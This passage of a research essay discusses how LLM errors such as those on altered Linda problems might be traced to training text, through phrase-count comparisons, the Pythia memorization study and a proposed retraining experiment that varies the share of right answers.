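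Exact matching also misses sources that differ slightly from the answer. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. On passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace was much worse than another method at ranking the true source near the top, because every new name interrupts the match. The new names and jobs in Dorst's altered Linda problems would interrupt matches in the same way.

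### Comparing probabilities with counts

A commenter on Dorst's post objected that his tests could not distinguish GPT-4's own biases from those of its training text, and suggested comparing the model's probabilities with counts of phrases. Suppose the text contains "cats are fluffy" 1,000 times and "cats are sleek" 2,000 times. If "fluffy" is not half as probable as "sleek" after "cats are" at a temperature of 1, the difference comes from the model. The commenter also asked whether the ratio would hold in different contexts, and for phrases that appear once or twice as well as those that appear millions of times.

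Frequency matching predicts this ratio only on average, because an article about Persian cats should make "fluffy" more probable. The prompt "cats are" on its own is also a particular context, with its own frequencies. A fairer test would use documents that the model has not seen, from the same source as its training data. Researchers would find every place where either phrase occurs and record the probabilities the model gives the two words there. If a third of the phrases end in "fluffy", a model that matches frequencies should give "fluffy" on average a third of the two words' combined probability.

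Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison on a large scale in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*. They used the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion weights and were trained on a public text collection called the Pile. They paired phrases in questions with related phrases in the answers and counted how often each pair appeared in the same document in the Pile. Then they checked whether the models assigned higher probabilities to the more common pairs.

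On trivia questions, the rank correlation was above 0.35 with the best choice of phrase length. It was weaker on MMLU and weakened further as the models grew. On school mathematics problems, the correlation was not significant. Wang and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memory for facts and more on generalization for reasoning.

They also tried predicting each token from the longest run of preceding words that occurs anywhere in the Pile. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) uses this method too. On trivia and MMLU, the method's predictions never matched the models' probabilities better than the paired phrases did.

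The study does not answer the commenter's question, because a rank correlation ignores the size of the differences. A model that gave "sleek" 99% and "fluffy" 1% would still rank them in the right order. We can also learn little from the mathematics result about how a model that can solve those problems does so, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of them.

### Counting right answers, then changing them

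To find out why models do well on the LSAT but fail altered Linda problems, researchers could count the right and wrong answers in a training text, change their proportions, and train new models. The text would have to be fully public, like Olmo 3's. An exact search would find copies of the original Linda problem but miss most variants, so researchers would have to search by meaning and check a sample by hand. For each document, they would record which answer it presents as correct and what kind of source it comes from. They would do the same for LSAT-type questions, and also record whether wrong answers to the same question match.

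They would then train several models from scratch, each on a different version of the text. The number, length and style of the relevant documents should stay the same, so that only the answers differ. Three changes would be especially useful:

| Change to the text | How to read the result |
|---|---|
| Raise the share of right answers to Linda-type problems from 15% to 85% | If the models do no better on new versions of the problem, their error does not come mainly from wrong answers in the text |
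| Keep the share of right answers to LSAT-type questions the same, but make the wrong answers agree | If accuracy falls sharply, the right answers had been winning because errors scatter |
| Give the right answers in textbooks and the wrong ones in chat, then swap them | If the models' answers to textbook-style and chat-style prompts also swap, the models are inferring the kind of writer |

The researchers would test the base models on new questions and record the probability of each answer at a temperature of 1. They could then give every model the same post-training and test it again. If the differences between the models disappeared, the shares in the pretraining text would matter little for finished models.

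The Linda half of the study would be easier. Documents about problems like Linda are probably a tiny part of any large collection, so researchers could edit them and leave almost everything else alone. Reasoning about arguments likely depends on many more documents, each with a small influence, as mathematics did in the study by Ruis and colleagues. Editing only the LSAT explanations might then change very little, and researchers might also have to edit ordinary arguments in news stories and forum posts. The models would also have to be large enough to do better than chance on LSAT questions.

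Cost is the main obstacle to finding the source of a model's biases by pretraining it on different texts. Itzhak and colleagues considered this experiment but rejected it as "costly and unrealistic". Short training runs like those for Olmo 3 would be cheaper, but they would show only the effect of text added late in training, which may differ from the effect of text used throughout.

Researchers have already done parts of this study in other settings. Kandpal and colleagues deleted documents and retrained a model, but only to test its knowledge of facts. Wang and colleagues compared a model's probabilities with counts from its training text, but did not compare right answers with wrong ones. Krestnikov came closest, using artificial mathematics to vary both the share of wrong answers and whether those answers followed a rule.
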